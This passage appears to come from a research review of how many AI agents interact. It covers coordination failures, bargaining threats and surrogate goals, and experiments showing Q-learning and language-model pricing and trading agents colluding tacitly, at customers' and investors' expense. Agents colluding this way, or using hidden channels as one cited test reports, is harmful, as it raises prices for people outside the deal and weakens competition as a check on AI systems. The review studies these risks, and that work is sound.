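Their main result puts an upper limit on how far the principals' average can fall short of the best available. In simplified form, it is

loss ≤ misalignment + *r* × (agents' mistakes + failure to cooperate) + miscalibration

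The misalignment term adds up the agents' shortfalls from perfect alignment, giving more weight to principals with more at stake. *r* converts the agents' scores into the principals' scores. For the two cars, *r* is 1 and every term is zero except the one for failure to cooperate, which is 4 − 3 = 1. This equals the passengers' average loss.

Miscalibration, where agents score preferences on different scales, is less obvious. Suppose a parking space is worth £10 to Ann and £6 to Bob. Ann's agent scores in pounds and records 10, while Bob's scores in units of 10p and records 60. Both agents are perfectly aligned with their principals, since changing the units doesn't change what anyone prefers. But if they cooperate by maximising their combined score, they will give the space to Bob. Cooperation between agents always involves some weighting of the people they represent, and loyalty doesn't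 determine what that weighting should be.

Sourbut and colleagues tested these ideas on randomly generated games. They varied one measure at a time and held the others at 0.9. For each value, they used 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The principals did better as each measure rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because coordinating is easy in such small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the limit on losses became less informative.

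These experiments check the mathematics but did not involve real AI systems. The measures would also be hard to use in practice, since few people could score every possible outcome. Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment fairly well from a sample of outcomes. Capability was much harder to estimate, because agents of fixed ability may never reach the outcomes that more capable agents would. Their model also assumes that principals never act for themselves, so it doesn't cover cases such as a passenger taking over the driving from an AI.

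### Language models competing for scarce resources

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time, such as a set of charging points. The agents used language models that were tiny by current standards, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. In each round, a model was given the number of agents that had tried to use the resource in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A separate program turned this prediction into a probability of trying. An agent gained a point if it used the resource when there was room or stayed away when too many tried, and otherwise lost a point. The main versions of the experiment ran 20 times at each capacity, with 500 rounds per run.

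Johnson compared five populations, from simple coin-flippers to agents that used different models, learned from results and formed groups. When the resource could serve three agents or fewer, the coin-flippers overloaded it least. When it could serve four or more, the two most sophisticated populations did best, and with room for five or more they hardly ever overloaded it. With room for only one agent, the group-forming population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents that tended to follow their model's forecast won 84.2% of the time. Since only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, these agents must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by staying away. They therefore mostly avoided a penalty and went without the resource, although Johnson describes them as profiting from the collective failure.

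The experiment is weak evidence for the claim in the paper's title. The coin-flippers had the right odds built in (two in seven for a resource that could serve two), while the other agents didn't know the capacity. Johnson also used outside software to form the groups, so the experiment doesn't show that language models form groups by themselves. It would also be risky to follow the advice to give seven electric cars identical cheap software when there are only two charging stations, because identical models that learned from results did worst.

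*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports a companion experiment that used much larger models and told them the capacity. Groups of three or four agents played 43 games. The larger models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, overloaded the resource 72.5% of the time, and the smaller ones 53.8%. Agents choosing at random with the right odds would have overloaded it about 26% to 31% of the time, depending on the game. The runs differed in other ways besides model size, so size may not explain the gap between large and small models. Those differences do not as easily explain why both did worse than random choice.

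Newer models have similar trouble. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told each agent to get its own job done on one of two simulated servers. In the key test, nine jobs remained with one round to go, and server A could take six jobs and server B two. The agents saw correct evidence that A, which had been down, was working again. With four of the five models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, nearly every agent then chose A, so B stood idle and six jobs got done instead of eight.

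The two cars crowd onto A because each benefits from doing so, whereas an agent here would have gained by switching to B. With everyone else on A, it had a six-in-nine chance of succeeding on A and was certain to succeed on B. The agents seem to have failed because they reasoned alike from the same information, even though doing so wasn't in any one principal's interest.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), by the same researchers, describes a larger version of this problem on simulated roads. Each day, 50 agents built on a small GPT-5.4 model chose between two identical roads. Travel took 60 minutes if they split evenly. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. Adding a warning that many others might switch to that road raised the average to 95.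 Nearly all the agents stayed on the crowded road to avoid a rush that didn't happen, although any one of them could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. They were still doing this after 100 rounds.

The effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting the GPT-5.4 model reason before choosing cut the average to between 70 and 75 minutes, but the newer GPT-6 Luna got stuck on one road when it reasoned, even without the warning, so more reasoning does not reliably fix the problem. Groups of 20 people given the same warning averaged about 62 minutes, apparently because some habitually followed the tip and others habitually avoided it. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80, so anyone represented by one of those agents would have done better choosing a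 road themselves.

Shared resources that can run down raise a further problem, since taking too much today leaves less for everyone tomorrow. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had groups of four GPT, Gemini or Grok agents, each instructed to keep itself running, draw on an energy reserve that slowly refilled. All three model families preserved the reserve when it could refill fast enough to meet their needs, and drew too much when it couldn't.

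### Clashing expectations

In many negotiations, several agreements would be stable once made, and the difficulty is settling on the same one. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get nothing. Once both have chosen the same slot, neither gains by changing its choice alone. But if each expects the other to give way, both insist on their own principal's favourite and no meeting happens.

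Developers can create conflict between agents while trying to make them fair. Suppose two companies each train agents by having copies deal with one another until they share gains and punish cheats. One company's agents learn to split profits equally, and the other's learn to split them in proportion to what each side invested. Each company's agents work well with one another. But when the two kinds negotiate a joint venture in which one side put up 80% of the money, each treats the other's offer as an attempt to cheat and punishes it, although both are following a rule that many people would call fair.

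Testing an agent alone or against copies of itself wouldn't reveal what happens when it meets a different agent. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that no framework requires or enables AI companies to test their agents against one another's.

Agents can also clash because they start with different beliefs about each other. Suppose one firm's agent considers threatening to do £100,000 of damage to a rival unless the rival pays £30,000. It can bind itself to carry out the threat, but the rival can't be sure whether it has. The rival's agent should pay only if it thinks the threat has more than a 30% chance of being real. The threatener assumes that anyone would put the chance at 60%, so it binds itself and makes the threat. But the rival's agent puts the chance at 10% and refuses, and the threatener does the damage, which neither side wanted.

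The damage wouldn't happen if both agents used the same estimate and knew it. If the estimate were above 30%, the rival would give in, and if it were below, the threatener would expect a refusal and have no reason to bind itself. But sensible agents can still reach different estimates, because they may have learned from different data and have little evidence about what another agent has privately committed to. They can't simply compare estimates either, since the target of a threat gains by pretending not to believe it.

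### Commitments and threats

An agent can gain an advantage by committing early. If one assistant visibly commits to its principal's favourite slot and can't back out, the other's best option is to accept. Both therefore have a reason to commit first, but if both do so before seeing what the other has done, they get nothing. The owners in the earlier machine sale did much the same when each told its agent to refuse anything less than £15 of the £20 gain.

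DiGiovanni and colleagues show that this can happen even when each agent can read the other's program before acting. One assistant may expect to meet a program that usually demands its own slot but gives way to anything that never yields. Against that program, never yielding is the best choice. If both assistants expect this and never yield, they will fail, and reading each other's code only lets them foresee it.

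SIPRI's essay describes a hypothetical case in which two states use AI agents for cyber attack and defence. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into the other state's network, and the defending agent learns that striking back works better than waiting. Each agent serves its state's stated goal, but the exchange could escalate into attacks with physical effects. The scenario shows why an agent's obedience is little reassurance to people who have told it to win, though the essay cites no case of such escalation between states.

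### Changing the game before the agents meet

One remedy is a mediator, an outside party that changes the rules or incentives. Suppose a traffic authority makes any car that has A to itself pay 2 to the car on B. If one car takes A, the other now gets 4 on B and only 3 on A, so it takes B, and each passenger ends up with 4. The cars still have to settle who goes where, but they can use a coin toss that both can see, since each gets 4 either way. Without the payment, the coin toss wouldn't work, because the car sent to B would do better by taking A as well.

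In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) argue that mediators should step in earlier, when firms are choosing which agents to build. In one of their examples, two firms' agents bargain over a contract. Each firm can use a strong model or a cheap one, and the second firm can also add a price-checking tool that gives it more bargaining power. Without a mediator, both firms use cheap models and the second adds the tool. Each gets 3.90, for a total of 7.80. If both had used strong models without the tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23, for a total of 8.14.

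If a platform bans the tool, both firms still choose cheap models, but the total rises to 8.47, which Madmon and Tennenholtz present as an improvement. But the first firm gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85, which is slightly less than the second got before. The second firm therefore has a reason to oppose the ban or find a way around it unless the first shares some of its gain.

A mediator can sometimes change behaviour by promising a payment it never has to make. Madmon and Tennenholtz imagine two firms whose agents need to use the same message format, though each firm prefers a different one. If the mediator promises to compensate the first firm for any mismatch when it uses its preferred format, that firm will always use that format. The second firm then does best to use the same format, so the mediator owes nothing. This works only if both firms believe that the mediator would pay.

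In Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment, giving each agent a different random number, with no instruction on how to use it, raised the average number of jobs done from 6.00 to 7.25 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Giving everyone in a group the same number helped Gemini much less and made Sol perform worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept sending everything to one server regardless of the numbers.

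Mediators work best where someone already controls access or prices, as a trading platform does. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that open networks often have no such authority, and that a badly designed intervention can do more harm than good. Rival states would also have to agree on a mediator they both trusted. And a mediator able to set the incentives of every important AI would hold a lot of power, which is a problem if the purpose of having many AIs is to keep anyone from ruling the rest.

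Agents that can read one another's code could manage with less outside help. In the joint project, each firm could submit a program that contributes if the other firm's program is identical and otherwise holds back. Neither then gains by switching to a different program, so both contribute and each firm gets 99. But this rule is fragile, because a harmless difference in the code is enough to end the cooperation. (The ability to make such deals could also help agents collude at the expense of outsiders.)

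DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a more flexible version. Each program keeps its usual bargaining strategy but first checks what would happen if both sides used theirs. If the result would be wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they switch to it. The two stubborn assistants would find that they were about to miss the meeting, so they would take the third slot, giving each principal 1 instead of nothing. Given certain assumptions about what the players believe, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that no player expects to do worse by using such a program. They also prove that players can guarantee themselves no less than their worst payoff from any efficient agreement.

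That guarantee protects against disaster but still allows a poor deal. The assistants' principals get 1 each, while either of the first two slots would have given them a total of 4. The proof also assumes that players can read each other's programs exactly and expect no punishment for offering to renegotiate. Today's language models don't fit the first assumption well, because even someone with a complete copy of a model can't easily work out what it will do. A short, readable program that limits what the model can agree to would be easier to check, but the other side would still need proof that this program was the one running.

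A third approach makes bargaining failures less harmful without changing the bargaining itself. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties that would otherwise fight over territory could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the land equals its chance of winning the war. Neither gives up any bargaining strength, and both avoid the fighting. Such an agreement is called a safe Pareto improvement because it leaves everyone at least as well off as the original contest would have, however that contest turned out.

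Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues applied a version of this idea to threats in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, telling it to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses the same $100 she would have spent on adverts, but Bob's business is unharmed.

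The researchers had GPT-4 draft scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand to get a set of 101. Each scenario paired an ordinary threat with a matching threat to burn money, to test whether models gave in to both equally often. Explaining the idea in the prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked best, closely followed by a method that uses three separate requests. In the first, the model detects a money-burning threat. In the second, it rewrites the threat as the ordinary one, and in the third, it decides how to respond without seeing the original. This three-step method also had the fewest side effects, changing the models' choices by only about 1% to 5% when money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

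Agents can follow such a policy fairly closely in simple cases, but the models tested were mostly from the GPT-4 generation and could only give in or refuse. Some tended to refuse all threats until the researchers changed their instructions. Real disputes allow many other responses, and it isn't always clear what the harmless version of a threat would be. Bob may still lose his place in the market, since the method doesn't make extortion less likely to succeed.

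It also depends on Alice believing that Bob's agent will treat the two threats alike. Bob would do better if his agent secretly refused the harmless threats more often. If Alice suspects this, she will go back to the adverts.

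## Testing whether trading and pricing AIs compete or collude

In most of the examples so far, better cooperation between agents would have spared their principals a loss. But cooperation can harm other people. When two sellers' agents stop undercutting each other, both sellers earn more because their customers pay higher prices. Rivals collude when they hold back from competing so that all of them earn more at the expense of others, with or without an explicit agreement. Anyone who hopes that rival AIs will keep one another in check needs to know how easily they collude.

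### Why rivals can keep prices high without talking

Suppose two shops sell the same product. Each earns £6,000 a week when they compete and £10,000 when both keep their prices high. If only one cuts its price, it takes most of the other's customers and earns £16,000 that week. If the shops were open for only one week, each would earn more by cutting its price, so both would, and each would earn £6,000.

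Shops that meet every week have more to lose. Suppose each keeps its price high for as long as the other does, but competes forever after any price cut. They don't need to discuss this, because each can see what the other charges. A shop that undercuts gains an extra £6,000 this week and then loses £4,000 in every later week. Whether that is worth it depends on how much next week's profit matters to the shop compared with this week's. Call this weight δ. If δ is 0.9, £1 next week is worth 90p now. Keeping the price high is the better choice if

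δ ≥ (deviation profit − collusive profit) ÷ (deviation profit − competitive profit)

With these numbers, δ must be at least (16 − 10) ÷ (16 − 6) = 0.6 for keeping the price high to be worth as much as undercutting. At exactly 0.6, both choices are worth £25,000. Keeping the price high forever is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25, and undercutting is worth 16 now plus 9 for all the later weeks of competition. At 0.5, undercutting is worth £22,000 and keeping the price high is worth £20,000.

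Most firms easily meet this condition. At an interest rate of 5% a year, £1 next week is worth about 99.9p today. The weight δ is lower if one of the shops might close soon, and the threshold is higher if price cuts are hard to notice. If a shop could earn £16,000 a week for two weeks before its rival reacted, δ would have to be at least 0.77. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes lowers the threshold, because it leaves almost no time to profit from a cut.

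But collusion that could last under this condition may never begin. Competing every week is also an equilibrium, since neither shop gains by raising its price alone. To move from competition to collusion without talking, the shops would have to settle on a price and each would have to punish the other's price cuts. Economists have generally thought this very hard for people, which is one reason competition law concentrates on explicit agreements. Experiments are needed to find out whether it is also hard for software.

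### Programs that learn prices by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They used Q-learning, a method from the 1980s in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging a certain price in a certain situation. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

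new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit just earned + δ × best entry in the new situation)

The learning rate α determines how fast new results replace old ones. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry, but it sometimes picks a price at random, less often over time.

In the basic version, two programs each chose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That gives 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The product cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.92. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and could not communicate. Their δ was 0.95, far above the roughly 0.4 needed for permanent punishment to keep prices at the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, nearly all of which continued until neither program had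 changed its strategy for 100,000 periods.

The measure was profit gain, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In a representative setting, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. Early laboratory studies of people often found this kind of collusion with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four, although some later studies found more of it.

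The programs might have earned high profits without learning to collude, simply because they hadn't discovered that a lower price would earn them more. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period, and both then returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for instance, the second program dropped its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. This punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and the program that made the cut lost about 3% to 4% of its long-run profit.

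They also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. When δ was 0.35, below the threshold, the gain fell to 16%, and much of that could come from having only 15 prices to choose from. Programs with no memory of past prices also priced almost competitively. The programs could therefore learn to compete when that was the only sensible strategy, so it is hard to dismiss the high prices as a failure to learn.

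### Language models that set prices

Unlike Q-learning programs, which need a great deal of practice, a language model can start setting prices at once. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents built on GPT-4 into nearly the same market. In each of a run's 300 periods, each agent saw the prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written for itself, and then chose a price. Its instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or price wars and no indication that the competitor was also an AI.

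Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. The first repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability. The second pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually sells more. Both produced prices and profits above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. A seller could easily write either version without thinking about competitors.

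A possible reason is that agents with the first set of instructions wrote more often in their notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound runs to an earlier period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, the price rose by an average of 0.039 on a product that cost 1 to make. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that is unlikely to explain both effects because they went in opposite directions.

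The evidence of punishment is weaker than for Q-learning. With the first instructions, when the competitor's price fell by 10p, the agent's own price fell by about 1p one period later. With the second, it fell by about 0.2p. The agents responded to each other, but this doesn't show that they responded strongly enough to make undercutting unprofitable. In another experiment, Fish and colleagues gave one agent the first instructions and its competitor the second. Both still priced above the competitive level, but the agent with the second instructions charged less and earned more.

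It also isn't clear that the agents weighed future profit as the formula assumes. A lower δ should make collusion harder, but when Fish and colleagues told agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. The instruction led the agents to write more about price wars, perhaps by drawing their attention to the future.

The problem persisted when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and the first instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. They also report the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. In auctions, colluding means bidding low. Agents whose instructions mentioned the benefit of low bids kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit, compared with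 0.6% for agents reminded that high bids win.

Language models can also divide up a market instead of raising a price together. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of AI-run firms that decided how much of several products to sell. If each firm specialises in different products, both face less competition. Half of the 90 runs without any rules ended in what the researchers classed as severe collusion, and a written ban did not reliably help. Three of the six pairings combined different models, including models from different companies, but the 50% figure covers all six pairings.

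In all these experiments the agents could influence each other only through the market. Fish and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### Two routes to collusion among AI traders

Unlike shops, traders collude by limiting the size of their trades. Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at £100 is really worth £112, and every thousand shares they buy raise the price by £1. For simplicity, assume they pay the final price for all their shares. If they compete, each buys 4,000, the price rises to £108, and each makes £16,000. If each buys only 3,000, the price stops at £106 and each makes £18,000. One who secretly bought 4,500 while the other bought 3,000 would make £20,250. By the earlier formula, the two can keep buying only 3,000 each if δ is at least about 0.53. The price then ends up £6 below the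 share's true value instead of £4, so other investors learn less from it.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied a more realistic version of this market, with informed speculators, a market maker who sets prices, and other investors, some of whom trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value. Because these unrelated trades also move the price, a speculator who sees it change can't be sure that a rival caused it. The researchers then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs.

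The programs earned more than competing traders would when noise was low or high, but not in between. According to Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, an unusual price is good evidence that someone has traded too much when noise is low. The programs learn to trade cautiously until the price crosses a threshold, then aggressively for a while as punishment. The two shops behaved similarly, but they responded to a rival's own action rather than to the market price.

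When noise is high, the programs can infer too little from the price for this to work. But noise also causes occasional large losses on aggressive trades. After such a loss, a program gives aggressive trading a low score and stops trying it, so it never learns that the strategy is profitable on average. If all the programs make this mistake, they all trade too cautiously and profit from one another's caution. Goldstein calls the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

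Both routes to collusion make it harder for others to trade and leave prices less informative, but they should differ in how long they last. A smarter trader could profit from collusion by error by not making the mistake, but it can't profit for long by breaking collusion by punishment, because the others will punish it. Better algorithms might therefore end collusion by error while making collusion by punishment easier.

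Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means having a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there is none. That is a fair point about ordinary usage and about blame, but investors who trade at worse prices lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

### Traders that plan ahead

Ordinary Q-learning programs react to what has worked before. Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes research with Goldstein and Ji on speculators that also anticipate how their current trades will change the market they face later.

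The simulated market includes trend followers, who buy because a price has been rising and sell because it has been falling. Suppose good news raises a share's true value from £100 to £110. The speculators buy together and push the price to £115. The followers see it rising and buy too, taking it to £125. The speculators then sell to them while the price falls back to £110, and the followers bear the loss. The same thing can happen in reverse after bad news. Other traders who know the share is overpriced could stop this by selling, but the model limits how much they can do.

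This scheme is harder to sustain than a high price. At £125, each speculator would like to sell before the others do, so a plan that suited everyone at the start stops suiting them just as it is about to become profitable. It is also hard to punish a speculator who drops out before a large bubble has formed. Even so, when the followers reacted strongly enough to price changes, the planning programs settled on a more elaborate version of the price-trigger rule that overcame both problems without communication.

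According to Goldstein, programs that only react did not produce the same pattern. Greater foresight therefore let the AI traders find a more harmful way to cooperate. Still, the result depends on a steady supply of followers, and real investors who kept losing money this way might learn to stop or take their money elsewhere.

### Long training, simple markets and unlike rivals

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel make the most detailed case against overinterpreting the Q-learning results. In *Artificial Collusion*, they argue that the programs learn to collude too slowly for it to matter to a firm. In one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years at one price change an hour.

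Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising well before the programs settle, and that firms can train programs in a simulation before using them. Simulated training only partly answers the objection. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old partner. But the gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Slow learning matters less in financial markets, where a program trading once a second would complete 850,000 periods in ten days. Language models largely remove the objection, since Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices within 300 periods, or ten months of daily price changes.

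Another objection is that the simulated markets are too simple. Adding complications has mostly weakened collusion without ending it. When demand varied at random, the profit gain in Calvano and colleagues' experiment fell from 85% to between 70% and 80%. When a competitor kept entering and leaving the market, the gain fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and undercutting was often profitable. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, by the same group, found that Q-learning programs given enough time can also collude when they can't observe their rivals' choices precisely. None of these experiments tested a situation that real firms face all the time, in which one firm's costs change and its rivals can't see it, so an innocent price cut looks like a betrayal.

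Differences between rivals may be the most serious problem for collusion. Den Boer and colleagues point out that the Q-learning sellers all use the same algorithm with the same settings, start at the same moment, and stick with it even though the first alternative rule the researchers tried earned more. Firms would almost need a cartel agreement to arrange that, in which case the algorithm would hardly be the cause of the collusion. Calvano and colleagues found that a rival could gain at most about 1.2% by using a better strategy against a fully trained program. But a firm would have to survive the training first, and Calvano and colleagues also list differences between algorithms as an open question.

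With language models, similarity is easier to explain, because two sellers who have never met can buy the same model and give it similar instructions. There is also some evidence that different kinds of agents collude with each other, from Fish and colleagues' pairs with mixed instructions and from the mixed pairs in the market-division experiment. However, in Fish and colleagues' mixed pairs, the agent that charged less did better than its competitor, so a seller who noticed this would have a reason to switch to that agent's instructions. If many sellers switched, prices would probably fall, but not to the competitive level, since pairs in which both agents used those instructions still priced above it.

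There is much less evidence from real markets. Fish and colleagues cite studies of German petrol stations and online selling to support the worry about pricing algorithms in general. They also cite a study by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. Collusion would produce this pattern, but so would software that is better at estimating what each customer will pay, and firms that adopt AI may differ from others anyway. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently begun using generative AI in pricing, so better evidence may come.

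There is even less evidence for trading, because researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. Goldstein argues that simulations are a good substitute, since an algorithm works the same way in a laboratory as in a real market. But the simulated market may differ from the real one, and the drop from 85% to 20% when programs met new partners shows how much such differences matter. Large trading firms that don't yet let AI decide trades by itself also can't collude in this way.

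There is therefore good evidence that pricing agents can collude, and with language models this no longer requires an unlikely set-up. How much they collude in real markets is unknown.

### Who gains, and whether the arrangement is stable

Collusion can enrich every principal whose agent takes part. The agents in these experiments followed their instructions, and an owner who tested one for loyalty would find that it earned good profits. The gains aren't always shared evenly. When one of the two sellers in Calvano and colleagues' experiments had lower costs, the less efficient seller gained proportionally more from collusion, but both earned more than they would have by competing.

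When trading or pricing AIs collude, customers pay for it, as do investors on the other side of a trade. Loyal agents of their own don't help them much, because an agent that compares every price can't find a low one if no seller charges it.

No owner has to choose any of this. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who has no wish to collude and, to be careful, asks the AI whether it might. When they put the question to GPT-4, it answered that it would not help with collusion. Several merchants could each do this, each act in good faith, and still end up charging their customers near-monopoly prices. (Who should then be liable is a separate question.)

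Collusion can be stable without being good for people. Where punishment makes undercutting unprofitable, no participant gains by leaving. Collusion also need not threaten the wider arrangement of rival AIs, at least in the sense of who is in charge, because owners can still change their agents' instructions or switch them off, and no agent or owner comes to rule the others. But the owners profit from leaving the agents alone. Customers would benefit from a correction but can't make one themselves. They can only buy less, support a new competitor, or ask a regulator to restrict or ban the agents.

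Collusion also weakens the case for relying on competition as a safeguard. Competing sellers are supposed to protect customers by keeping one another in check, but here they stopped without any of them breaking a rule or misleading its owner. Agents could in principle collude against the people they represent in the same way, but pricing experiments don't test that.

### Telling collusion from ordinary high prices

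A high price is poor evidence of collusion, because costs may be high, the product may be unusually good, or there may be few sellers. Even in Calvano and colleagues' competitive benchmark, two sellers charged 47% more than the product cost them. An observer therefore has to compare prices with what competing sellers would charge in the same market, which requires some knowledge of costs and demand.

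If prices are higher than that, the sellers may be colluding or may have made a mistake. The forced price cut can distinguish the two, and it can also identify sellers who were competing all along:

| Why the price is high | Seller's profit during a forced cut | Seller's profit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| High costs or few sellers | Falls | Soon returns to normal |
| Sellers' mistake | Rises | No lasting loss |
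| Collusion | Rises | Falls by more than the cut gained |

The observer has to look at profits because a rival's reaction can be misleading. A competing seller may also lower its price after a rival does, simply to keep its customers. But after small forced price cuts, both of Calvano and colleagues' programs dropped their prices below the level of the cut before raising them again. This is harder to explain as an effort to keep customers, because sellers that were only adjusting to a slightly cheaper rival would have no reason to go so low.

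By this test, the Q-learning sellers colluded. AI traders in quiet markets appear to have colluded too, while those in noisy markets made a shared mistake. Fish and colleagues' results with language models are partial evidence of collusion. They show prices well above the competitive level and some reaction to rivals, but don't establish that undercutting would have cost the agents more than it earned.

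An investigator can check the result in two more ways. The first is to retrain the programs without memory of past prices. If punishment was keeping prices high, they should fall. The second is to replace one seller with a program designed to earn as much as it can against the other. If the replacement earns much more than the original seller did, the high prices were probably a mistake rather than collusion.

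These tests require access to the algorithms. Someone who has only a record of prices can look for sudden price wars followed by slow recoveries, but a change in costs could produce a similar pattern, and successful collusion may produce no price wars at all. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a firm's pricing algorithm and test it in a copy of the market. Investigators could then rerun the algorithm many times with one price changed, which they can't do with a human manager's decisions.

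For language models, investigators would also need the exact model version, the instructions and any notes the agent kept. They would learn little from the instructions alone, because those that led to near-monopoly profits look harmless. The agent's written reasoning is more useful but may not reflect what drives its choices, so Fish and colleagues altered the notes and measured the effect on prices. The same model can also set different prices from identical information, so a single test run would be weak evidence for or against collusion.

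## Testing how a market of AIs behaves under stress

Most of the pricing and trading experiments described so far took place in calm markets. A crash is a harder test, because agents that compete on an ordinary day may all start selling, or all stop buying, at once. No market dominated by language models has crashed yet, so the evidence comes from failures of simpler programs and from simulations.

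### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes, then quickly recovered. Compliance Week reported that a preliminary official inquiry had found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US share and futures trading, later reconstructed the day's events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

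Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and prices had been falling. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. E-Minis are futures contracts that follow the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands, the program would try to sell 900 in the next minute. The sale took about 20 minutes, though the same company had once taken more than five hours to sell this many contracts.

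High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts. These programs don't hold contracts for long, and from about 2:41 they sold heavily. There were few other buyers, so the programs traded contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The heavier trading also made the fund's program sell faster, although part of that volume was the same contracts being resold repeatedly.

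The price fell 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 and another 1.7% in about 15 seconds after that. By then, offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of what they had been that morning. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, more buyers had appeared, and the price soon began to rise. With enough buyers there, it kept climbing even though the fund's program went on selling until about 2:51.

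Meanwhile, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that paused automatically after a large price move, so that staff could check what was happening. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some customers' orders then traded against placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, at prices as low as a cent and as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most share prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m.

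*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined records of individual E-Mini trades and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. That pattern could still make the fall worse. Programs that hold only small positions, and only briefly, can't absorb a very large sale by trading as usual.

Almost all the programs followed their owners' instructions that afternoon. The fund's program sold at the rate its owner had chosen, and the pauses worked as designed. But together the programs produced a result that few of the owners wanted and none could have fixed alone. The market recovered within half an hour, so the crash is evidence that such a market can break suddenly, but not that it stays broken.

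### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

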